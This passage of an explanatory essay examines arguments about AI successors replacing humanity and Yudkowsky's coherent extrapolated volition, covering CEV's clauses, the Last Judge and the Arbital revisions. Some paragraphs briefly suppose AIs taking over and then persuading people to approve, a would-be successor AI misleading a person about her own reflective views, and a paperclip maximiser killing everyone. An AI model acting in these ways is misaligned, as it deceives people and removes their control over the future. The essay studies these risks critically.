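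Suppose instead that the aliens harm nobody and merely give excellent arguments for having no more children. This case is much closer to Shiller's proposal. A resister could no longer appeal to the right to life, and would have to say that humanity is worth continuing or that loyalty is reason enough. Williams's defence of loyalty gives the resister some support that rights cannot, though many readers will find the resister's position less obvious than when the aliens came to kill.

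Williams also thinks that humans and aliens could share moral principles and still be too different to live together. They might do best to make a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. The same could be true of humans and AIs.

### How much loyalty permits

Loyalty could mean giving each human's interests extra weight, but this would make little difference to the successor argument. If 10^20 digital lives could replace 8 billion humans, they would outnumber the humans by more than 10 billion to one. Someone who gave each human a million times the weight of a digital life would still have to favour replacement.

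Family loyalty suggests a better model for favouring humanity. A parent may pay for a child's piano lessons with money that could have saved a stranger, without claiming that the lessons matter more than the stranger's life. But the parent may not steal the stranger's kidney, even to save the child. Loyalty affects whom we must help much more than whom we may harm. By this standard, racism is wrong wherever it takes away other people's rights. Favouritism can also be wrong when it does no comparable harm, as when an employer hires only white people. But family loyalty rests partly on shared lives and affection, which are hard to extend to 8 billion strangers.

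By this standard, people could refuse to build successors or to hand over the Earth to them, but they could not enslave or destroy peaceful successors who already existed just because they weren't human. For example, loyalty to humanity would not justify bombing a million conscious digital minds living quietly on the Moon, even if those minds would probably overtake humanity within a century.

A utilitarian who counted humans and AIs equally might favour attacking the minds on the Moon out of fear. If there were a 10 per cent chance that these minds would one day kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800 million, far more than the million an attack would cause. But the minds could do the same calculation about us. Most people would want to try inspections, treaties or limits on weapons first, and would doubt that anybody may kill a million innocents over a 10 per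 cent risk. It would be far better to face these questions before creating such minds, when refusing to create them would kill no one.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a reason to keep humanity that does not rest on loyalty to a group. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Someone who would happily swap a fine statue for a slightly finer one cares about the amount of value, but not about the statue itself. Cohen thinks we can also value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. He also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit ourselves.

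All three could apply to humanity, since it is valuable, it is ours, and nobody living chose it. But Cohen's bias has limits, and a review of the collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* calls it "non-absolute". If a human future scored 100 and its replacement scored 110, the bias might justify preferring the human future. Successionists often claim that the replacement would be billions of times better, and a modest bias would not obviously outweigh a difference that large.

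A modest bias towards humanity could be enough to justify leaving humans the Earth or the Solar System, since successors would give up so little, but not to justify keeping every galaxy for humans. Cohen's argument could also protect the successors, because once they exist and are valuable, it gives a reason to keep them even if humans later find a way to make something better.

Philosophers disagree about why we should keep existing things. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. A perfect copy of the statue would then be worth less than the original. Humanity has a history that no successor could duplicate, but on this account a large enough gain could still outweigh it. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*,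 Quigley (2024) bases the reason on psychology, because we become attached to things that are part of our lives and it hurts to lose them. That gives people alive now a strong reason to keep humanity going, but a later generation that had grown up among AIs and felt closer to them would have a much weaker one.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that the value of our own lives depends on strangers who do not exist yet, much more than we usually notice. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He then imagines that everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but no one new is born. He thinks many activities would lose their point in both cases. Cancer research might not produce results in time, and even writing a novel or a piece of music might seem less worthwhile.

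AIs could inherit some of these projects but not others. A mathematician might be content for an AI to finish a proof. But a cancer researcher wants to help people who get cancer, and somebody passing on a language or a religion may want human children to grow up in it. Danaher's hope that artificial offspring could give our lives meaning therefore looks plausible only for some people. Scheffler's argument also depends on what people care about. It shows that the end of humanity would be bad for people with such projects, but not that humanity's continuation would matter if nobody cared about it.

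### The argument on LessWrong

Nina Panickssery defends partiality without much theory in her 2025 post *Why I am not a successionist*. She accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. She opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and she would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a good successor, but she objects to choosing replacement on the grounds that the successor would be better.

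Panickssery would accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The story is a flawed test of partiality, because sterilising the chimps would violate their rights even if the llamas did it gently.

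One commenter replies that an inborn preference is not enough to justify favouring humanity, since he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another objects that this urge interferes with our other goals, while love of our own kind need not. The first commenter thinks such love can interfere, because a world with room only for humans would have less happiness and less variety of thought. Before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and feel the joy he feels when he watches a child play and learn.

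Another commenter doubts that people would approve of every step even within one life, because his 2010 self would have been horrified by changes that his 2025 self fully endorses. This is a serious problem for Panickssery's condition. Requiring approval in advance may rule out ordinary growing up, but if approval afterwards is enough, successors could meet the condition just by approving of what they have become.

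Commenters in the thread also return to the dispute between person-affecting and total views. One says that leaving AIs uncreated frustrates nobody. An opponent answers that he is very glad to exist and that beings like him would be too, but neither persuades the other.

A further comment proposes a deal between two moral outlooks. "Mundane Mandy" wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and respects things that people hold sacred. "Galaxy-brain Gavin" is impartial, doesn't care what minds run on, and wants as much value as possible. Mandy would get everything within 1 billion light years and Gavin everything from there out to 45 billion. Another commenter points out that only about 10 billion light years are reachable. If galaxies are evenly spread, Mandy would get a thousandth of the reachable volume, or about 4 million of the 4 billion galaxies mentioned earlier.

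The deal sounds generous, and one person wonders whether Mandy cares about anything beyond the Solar System. Others reject it because Mandy may not want to risk everything she loves for a small chance at Gavin's utopia. Some people also care about what happens everywhere. For example, someone who hates factory farming would not accept a region full of factory farms in exchange for a region full of vegans.

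*Alignment and succession*, a later series on the same forum, separates the idea that humans should no longer steer the future from the idea that a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be as good as ours or better. A person could want AIs to govern and still want humans to be there. The series compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. It argues that if we cannot list everything we value in a forest, we should not trust a list of everything we value in people.

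A commenter thinks the example of plastic plants makes the question too easy, because most American forests have already been logged several times, and a better forest might have enormous trees, more animals and no mosquitoes. The reply is fair, but it shows only that some replacements would be improvements, not how to recognise one before cutting down the forest.

The author's own remedy is a kind of territoriality in which people may defend themselves and their lineage without proving that they are the best use of the universe. The earlier objection that powerful AIs could claim the future by the same rule applies here too. The commenter who raised it adds that the founders of AI companies could use the rule to defend their business. A right against conquest works better because it protects everyone and limits what everyone may do. Another commenter feels no more attached to humans 10,000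 years from now than to AIs, and regards neither as "us". Panickssery can accept this too, if her claim is that people *may* favour humanity and not that they must.

### What people say when asked

Panickssery expects most people to share her wish for human descendants, and says that a large fraction of AI safety researchers would endorse humans being replaced by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. A commenter denies the claim about researchers. Neither cites a survey. The survey of effective altruists described earlier does not settle the disagreement, because someone can think that most future value lies in digital minds without wanting them to replace us.

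Experiments on extinction provide some indirect evidence. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Counting only deaths gives the opposite result, because in a world of 8 billion people the first 99 per cent is 7.92 billion deaths and the last 1 per cent is 80 million. Someone who agrees with Parfit finds extinction uniquely bad because it also destroys the future.

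Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. Participants thought that people should prevent human extinction, but did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to think about the long term. Participants did find human extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to focus on the immediate death and suffering.

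So people seem to think first of the deaths of living people, which fits the claim about rights better than the claim about continuation. But the result for less harmful extinction suggests that some people also care about continuation when they aren't focused on the deaths. That would matter for a gradual, peaceful replacement, which might involve no violent deaths.

The result about utopia has two possible explanations. Participants might have wanted humans to enjoy that future, or they might have wanted it to contain a lot of happiness, whoever enjoyed it. The study compared humanity's survival with its loss, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by asking people about the same utopia twice, once with human descendants in it and once with equally happy AIs. They would also need a version in which everyone now alive lives out a full life, so that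 people's answers don't depend on their objections to killing.

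## How coherent extrapolated volition works

Coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to find out what people would want after learning and thinking a great deal more. Surveys record what people want now, but someone who prefers a utopia with human descendants might change their mind after meeting the AIs, and someone who is happy to hand everything over to them might soon regret it.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is to have box B, because Fred wants the diamond and would choose B if he knew where it was. Anyone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without helping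 him.

Fred needs only one fact to get this right. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have rejected many of his present beliefs. Some of his existing wishes still bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

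Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for a procedure that derives Fred's volition from facts about his mind. The AI would start with a model of Fred's mind and work out how his choices would change if he were improved in certain ways. A dynamic can be bad, as in Yudkowsky's example of imagining Fred replaced with a potted plant and reading his volition from the waving leaves. So the definition has to say which changes to Fred count as improvements.

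### What each clause adds

The **"knew more"** clause covers the diamond. It gets harder to apply if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty, because then he has no consistent wish for anyone to follow.

**Thought faster** refers to what you would want if you had more time to think. Suppose you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, you would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses this clause to cover thinking better, for example with more neurons.

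**Were more the people we wished we were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would get stronger over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

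The moral result depends largely on this clause, which helps Steve only because of the kind of person Fred hopes to become. Another man might be ashamed of his mercy and hope to become less merciful. Yudkowsky thinks most people want to be better in a sense he would recognise, but he calls his grounds for this worthless because they are only intuition.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI should account for how people change one another's minds, rather than work out what each person would become in isolation. It should include the social pressures that make people kinder, but it may leave out others, such as the competition to make the most appealing trashy television.

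Yudkowsky lets people decide for themselves which of their pressures and desires to include. Under two further clauses, the AI should extrapolate and interpret our wishes as we wish it to. The AI first determines whether Fred wants a particular desire to count, and then what kind of AI he would want.

This could easily become circular, because the AI would need to know what "wiser" means before it could work out what a wiser Fred would call wisdom. It can instead start by working out what Fred would call wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then extrapolate a Fred who is wiser by that definition and repeat the process. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your present self.

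People's volition converges when they would want the same thing whichever way their future went. If Fred might become either a monk or a gambler, his volition does not converge on how to live, and the AI should keep both lives open until he decides. Volitions cohere when different people's wishes agree. If Fred wants to drain a lake and his neighbour wants to fish in it, their wishes interfere with each other.

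### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far anyone should trust an extrapolation. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, there is spread in your volition about bananas. Muddle is self-contradiction. If you would not want the banana once you had it, but would complain if you didn't get one, your volition is muddled, however well the AI can predict you.

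Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once somebody explained it, as Fred would about the diamond. At medium distance, the answer would seem obvious only after a long education and a lot of argument. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder at medium distance. At long distance, you would find your volition incomprehensible, not merely annoying or outrageous.

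A volition can do well on one measure and badly on another. An AI might be almost certain what you would want after a thousand years of reflection, with little spread or muddle, yet you might not understand the result. The wish to be a better person usually adds distance, but it can increase or reduce spread. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, which would reduce spread. But spread could increase if someone were unsure what kind of person to become, since that might leave millions of later choices uncertain too.

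Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should stay within a short distance of what the friend says he wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting one another and far too willing to interfere for someone's own good. He thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions. If it warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and the AI shooting him.

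### When many people disagree

In the main part of the 2004 paper, coherence depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how clear it is, so it is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but if each weak, muddled wish had a weight of 0.1 and each strong, clear one had a weight of 1, then in a group of 100 people the 60 would have a combined weight of 6 and the 10 would have 10.

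He also wants forbidding an outcome to require much less agreement than bringing one about. Ruling out one of a million possible futures leaves people with 999,999, while steering humanity into one takes away all the others. Forbidding every future but one is the same as choosing that one, so it would need just as much agreement.

Distance and spread should also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but he doesn't think it should encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake.

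Later in the same paper, he takes much of this back. He says he had conflated designing a "Nice Place to Live" with designing the first procedure for finding out what people want. He now regards the rules about coherence and influence as features of the Nice Place to Live. They belong in the first procedure only if they don't make that procedure too hard to change.

Yudkowsky worries that a rule requiring compromise can prevent its own repeal. Suppose a constitution needs 90 per cent support for any amendment, and 85 per cent of people want to lower that threshold to 60. They can't, because lowering the threshold also needs 90 per cent support. He wants a win strong enough to rewrite the first procedure entirely, without settling for something like a political compromise.

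This weakens the protection for minorities. In the questions and answers at the end of the paper, he repeatedly describes the result as a majority vote of extrapolated wishes. He considers a world in which only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient minds and torture them. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI in advance. If he wrote ten rights, he says, he would get at least three of them wrong, and imposing them on humanity would amount to taking over the world. He thinks humanity's extrapolated wishes would probably include such a bill.

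### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky's name for the first procedure is the initial dynamic. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster and so on, and how much spread, muddle and distance those changes involve.
3. It looks for agreement on what code humanity would want to run.
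4. If it finds enough agreement, and any final check allows it, it replaces itself with that code. Otherwise it stops.

The initial dynamic's replacement could be a better version of CEV, a constitution, a legislature or something that isn't an AI at all. So the initial dynamic is meant to determine which solution people want, and the programmers only need to make it good enough to do that well.

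Yudkowsky contrasts CEV with giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Suppose human psychology has 245 drives, and a list of ten principles somehow captures ten of them perfectly. The AI would then ignore the other 235, and people could lose their liberty, for instance, because the AI was keeping them safe. A list also cannot correct itself if the programmers were wrong. CEV would search for outcomes that people would later regret and change the rules before those outcomes happened.

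He gives a similar reason for not simply giving each person their own extrapolated wish. Somebody would have to write the rules for how the wishes affect one another, and no individual's wish could change those rules. A collective procedure could replace itself with an individual one, but not the reverse.

The programmers would still have some influence over the result, because different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standard. Yudkowsky says he could accept that as long as every outcome was a good place to live. People who would have preferred another outcome might be less willing to accept it, especially if the programmers had known which outcome each starting definition would produce.

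The first step also raises a moral problem. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, so an AI that simulated billions of lives to discover what people want could create billions of sentient minds and then delete them. Yudkowsky hopes that cruder models would be enough. For example, the AI might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on something, without being able to predict any one of them exactly. But he admits that avoiding sentient models might bias the results and could prevent the extrapolation from starting.

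### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggests that before the programmers irrevocably start the AI, they could have a Last Judge look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded for this role. Yudkowsky is not sure whether a finished theory would require a Last Judge.

Yudkowsky restricts the judge to one answer because he distrusts the judge's sense of horror as well as the AI. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might doubt that abolition had been a good idea. Yudkowsky thinks a good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today. The judge would therefore have to tell moral progress from moral disaster, which is very hard. The programmers were using CEV partly because they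 didn't trust themselves to make that distinction.

Yudkowsky would allow an off switch but not a steering wheel, meaning that a judge could reject an outcome but not choose one. But a judge who can reject enough outcomes is in effect choosing. A single yes-or-no decision gives the judge at most 1 bit of influence over the future, while the power to keep rejecting outcomes until they reach their favorite of 16 gives them 4 bits. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3.

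The AI might also stop before it produces a result to judge. If spread and muddle make humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. The AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. He would let it try asking its questions in a second order before giving up, but not search through every possible order, because a large enough search could produce apparent agreement where none exists.

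Disagreement about some things would not stop the whole process. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a clarification from Yudkowsky that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, and elsewhere keep acceptable options open.

### What changed on Arbital

The 2004 paper describes what a first superintelligence should do. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the basic idea but recommends CEV only for a project's second advanced AI, and only if its makers are extremely confident they can align it with a complicated goal.

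The first AGI should be a "Task AGI", an AI with broad abilities that carries out limited tasks for its makers. They would use it for one relatively simple act, to remove the immediate danger of somebody else building a catastrophic AI. CEV is much harder because it gives the AI an open-ended mission, and its terms, such as "know more", are complicated and already involve values. The AI would first have to learn what its makers meant by them. Arbital considers it unlikely that anyone would get all this right on the first attempt.

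This makes the plan safer, but two steps must succeed instead of one. The makers would have to keep the first AI limited, then give up the power it brought them and go on to the second. For this reason, Arbital presents CEV partly as something people can commit to before they know what it will recommend.

It compares people who disagree about morality to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's number or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But both could accept an AI that weighed the evidence by the rules of probability and favoured simple theories, since each expects it to prove them right. People who disagree about morality might similarly agree to let an AI work out what everyone would want on reflection.

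Two people's extrapolated wishes might simply differ, whereas the electron has one mass whatever scientists believe. Arbital accepts this, but thinks that neither person could give others a good reason to follow theirs alone. One commenter replies that the two could still argue about how much weight each person should get, and that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

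Arbital's short definition is also narrower than the original. It includes knowing what the AI knows, considering all the arguments, and having better self-knowledge and self-control, but drops growing up together. On disagreement, it moves back towards the weighted version of coherence by using Bostrom's imaginary parliament, in which delegates represent different views and bargain with one another. A small group can therefore use most of its influence on the decision it cares about most.

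The result depends heavily on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In one version, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the lottery is worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would do better to give up the whole future in exchange for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky added this problem to the page in 2023 and credited it to Thomas Cederborg. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

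Arbital also describes a final check by a Last Judge, whose refusal might set off explosives in the room so that the programmers would learn only that the answer was no. It then suggests letting an extrapolation of the people who contributed to the project approve or reject the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everybody else if given unchecked power. After a second rejection, the AI would shut down. This could stop a majority from voting to torture artificial minds, but only if the contributors were kinder than the majority.

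### Advice from an idealised self

CEV belongs to a family of philosophical theories that define what is good by what somebody would think under ideal conditions. In Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory of 1952, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. This observer is nobody in particular, like the one Williams criticised. An ideal-adviser theory defines what is good for you by what an improved version of you would advise.

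Ideal-adviser theories try to correct your mistakes without making your good depend on something you might not care about at all. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, sees the appeal of tying a person's good to their own motives, because it is otherwise hard to explain why they should take an interest in it. In Peter Railton's 1986 theory, your good is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. Railton asks what this adviser would want for you because what the adviser wants for itself may be useless to you. For example, if you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you would already know and have no wish to look it up.

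CEV differs from these theories because it combines the wishes of many people and is meant to guide an AI's actions. But people now often use the term for what an idealised version of one person would want, and a procedure that begins with individuals may have the same problems as the ideal adviser.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He thinks you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can bias how you experience another. If the adviser lived all your possible lives in turn and remembered ruling an empire, it could not find out what village life is like for somebody who has never left the village. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. But remembering village life as somebody who has also ruled an empire is different from living it, so the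 adviser might still misjudge it. Sobel adds that recovering all the memories at once might drive the adviser mad.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar objection. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article that choosing an ice cream flavour does not change your tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity does. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. L. A. Paul gives a more extreme case in *Becoming a Vampire*. You cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, so you cannot compare that life with your own beforehand. Choosing whether to stay human or become a vast digital mind could be at least as hard.

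Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that her argument applies to advisers who know everything about a person's options. She might accept one who knows only as much as that person could know. CEV could come closer to this by extrapolating only to a medium distance, though it would then correct fewer mistakes.

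Rosati also doubts that people have to care what their advisers want. Somebody who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self loves it. Beaulieu (1997) answers that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, and the clause about the people we wish we were uses the same idea. A callous man has some reason to listen to a kinder version of himself if he wishes he were kinder, but he may have none if he doesn't.

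A 2012 LessWrong post by lukeprog and crazy88 applies these objections to CEV and argues that CEV has an easier task than a theory of value. It only has to help an AI find out what is good for a person, accurately enough to lead to a decent future, rather than define it. *Against utilitarianism*, by the writer Gwern, likewise attributes much of the force of Sobel's argument to the assumption that the adviser must never be wrong, though a fallible adviser, such as a doctor, can still be worth listening to.

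But not everyone who likes CEV can use this defence. Arbital also endorses a companion theory on which "right" refers to what a person's extrapolated volition would want. On that theory, a flaw in the idealised self is a flaw in the definition of what is right. The philosopher David Enoch asks why such a theory should idealise people at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and there would be nothing to check if the watch's reading determined the correct time.

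The LessWrong post suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament of many versions of you, which start at different ages and develop in different ways. They would vote and trade, and none would have to remember every life, though this means none could compare all the lives. Whoever chose the members might also fill the parliament with versions that had gone mad. One commenter asks why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when nobody accepts it as a final solution to comparing different people's interests.

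In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model yet offered, but he doesn't think the adviser should adopt the tastes of every self it considers. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, and he doesn't want the AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. He would have his present values, including his concern for his future selves, judge those future experiences. This deals with heroin, but it might also lead somebody who has never cared for music to dismiss a life devoted to it. He says that his proposal moves Sobel's difficulty into the definition of volition more than it resolves it.

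Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who had known perfection might conclude that you would be better off dead than living your ordinary life, as people sometimes feel about living with severe brain damage. If idealised people looked down on human life like this, they might also approve of replacing it. Yudkowsky traces the problem to a known human bias that makes losses feel about 2 to 2.5 times as large as equal gains. An adviser without this bias would not treat your life as a loss compared with its own, and would see how much you could gain from improvements. Another commenter thinks the obvious advice would be to raise you to the adviser's level.

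It may also be a mistake to expect a ranking of every possible life. A commenter on Gwern's analysis suggests that two lives may be incomparable if some of your well-informed selves recommend one and others recommend the other. CEV can allow for this by treating the disagreement as spread and leaving both lives open. This works well for a person choosing between a monastery and a casino, but less well for a choice that is harmful to leave open, such as whether to hand the future to successors.

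## What coherent extrapolated volition implies about losing control

Whether CEV would hand the future to successors matters in different ways depending on how CEV is used. The 2004 paper proposes it as a goal to give an AI. People also use it as a measure of how good a future is and as a theory of what "right" means. Rob Bensinger, who put together Soares's scale of futures, often uses CEV more loosely to refer to what is good or valuable. For example, to decide how heavily to tax luxury goods, he would try to estimate what his own extrapolated self would think about fairness and compassion.

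| Use of CEV | Question it answers | What follows if CEV favours successors |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for an AI | What should the AI do? | The AI hands over, unless a final check stops it |
| Yardstick for outcomes | How good is this future? | A future run by successors can score highly, whoever brought it about |
| Theory of "right" | What do we mean by "right"? | Handing over is right, at least for people whose own extrapolated wishes favour it |

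Someone can accept one use of CEV and reject the others. A person might think CEV is the best available description of a good future and still not want anyone to build an AI that pursues it, because the first attempt would probably go wrong. Someone else might support CEV as a fair way to settle who programs the AI, while believing on religious grounds that goodness has nothing to do with human wishes.

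### Do people have to defer to it?

In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV has "no moral authority". If it did something he disagreed with, he might have missed the reasons for it, but the extrapolation might also be mistaken, or his own extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's. He would feel no obligation to change his mind, and he would go on making his own decisions so that he could one day "grow up and vote". He also thought that an AI running CEV should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might come to rely on it instead of doing their own philosophy. If they then asked what they would want on reflection, they would learn only that they would ask the AI.

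Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* seems to give extrapolated wishes much more authority, because it identifies what is right with what they would favour. It compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. If there are six, people can miscount them, and a pill that made everyone see seven would not add one. Likewise, a pill that made you want to murder children would not make murder right. Yudkowsky had already argued in *The meaning of right* that rightness is an abstract computation that does not depend on the state of anyone's brain.

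The two positions are closer than they look, because the 2004 remark is about humanity's combined wishes and Arbital's theory is about each person's own. Suppose humanity's CEV favours handing the galaxy to successors, but Alice's own extrapolated wishes oppose it. On Arbital's theory, the handover is wrong in Alice's sense of "wrong", and she is not mistaken to object. If her extrapolated wishes also favour the handover, her objection is an error, like a miscount. She could not check this herself. Arbital says that a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI could tell her what she would conclude, but an AI that hoped to become the successor would have a reason to tell her that she would agree.

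The pill example also bears on Bales's case of an AI that shapes what people want. If an AI took over and then persuaded everyone to be glad, their gladness would not make the takeover right in today's sense of the word. The later people could reply that *their* extrapolated wishes approve. The theory has to separate valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as Arbital's example of a spiral pattern that hacks the brain, to decide which changes count as learning. Where to draw that line is itself a moral question, and the answer could determine whether people who accepted successors count as persuaded or manipulated.

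One standard objection goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. If "good" simply meant "what my extrapolated self would want", it would be pointless to ask whether what my extrapolated self would want is good. But it doesn't seem pointless, particularly if that self wants humanity to end. Arbital replies that two things can be identical even when it takes a lot of thought to see that they are. That explains why the question feels open, but it doesn't prove that the two are identical.

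Arbital's theory also gives no reason to expect a successor to do what is right. A paperclip maximiser could understand perfectly that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway, without any error of reasoning. So people who hand over power cannot count on a successor's intelligence to make it act morally.

### What counts as an okay outcome

Yudkowsky used CEV as a yardstick when he set up a prediction market for people to bet on the question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* An outcome counts as "okay" if it achieves at least 20 per cent of the "cosmopolitan value" that a full CEV done correctly could have achieved, and if existing humans do not suffer death or any other awful fate.

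Neither condition mentions human control. The percentages in the table below are invented, except for the third. That one is the share of value that would remain if humans lived comfortably with a millionth of the reachable galaxies and value grew linearly with resources.

| Future | Share of the value CEV could achieve | Existing humans | Okay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone, then build a splendid civilisation | 90% | Die | No |
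| People live long lives, choose to have no children and leave everything to successors | 60% | Live well | Yes |
| People live comfortably on a tiny share, and AIs waste the rest | 0.0001% | Live well | No |
| People keep control but squander most of their chances | 10% | Live well | No |

Human control is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a future to be okay. The third future misses the threshold by a factor of 200,000. But if value grows with the logarithm of resources, the people in that future might keep 70 per cent of the value, which would easily meet the threshold. So two people could agree on the definition and on every fact about this future, and still disagree about whether it is okay.

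The 20 per cent threshold does not follow from any theory, and a future just below it would not be much worse than one just above it. It is also unclear what the 20 per cent is a share of. In 2004, Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give civilisation emergency first aid and leave the rest to them. The value of that future would depend on what people then did, so the 20 per cent has to be a share of the most value they could have achieved.

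The condition on existing humans is stricter than anything in Soares's scale, which measures only value. It rules out a takeover that kills people, however good the result. But it covers only people alive now, so a peaceful end to humanity could meet it. It also leaves open whether living under a benevolent AI forever is an awful fate. Sparrow, who objects to people being pets at all, might say it is, while the AI company employee who hoped for a benevolent ruler presumably would not.

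The market has one exception. If civilisation collapses before anyone builds powerful AI, and a wiser civilisation later rises and handles AI well, the outcome counts as okay even if many people now alive die. This may be because no AI would have killed them, but it means the condition does not always protect people now alive.

### Could CEV choose successors?

CEV does not rule out a future that humans do not control. Its initial dynamic can replace itself with whatever people would want, and Yudkowsky's list of possible replacements includes a god. He distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were. If people cared most about love, laughter and compassion, they might conclude that other minds could have more of all three, and give up control to them.

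Learning more might push them in the same direction. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom warn that super-beneficiaries could make the world more valuable from an impartial point of view while making ordinary moral norms much more demanding for everyone else. An extrapolated person who followed those norms however demanding they became might agree to give up a great deal.

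But extrapolated people might still want to live and be free, and Yudkowsky says that CEV takes these wishes into account. He says he can imagine turning the world over to wishes that nobody today could understand, but only for a reason that people could understand. Otherwise he finds it hard to remember why he should care. An argument for successors that made sense only after a million years of reflection would not meet that condition unless people today could see why they should trust it.

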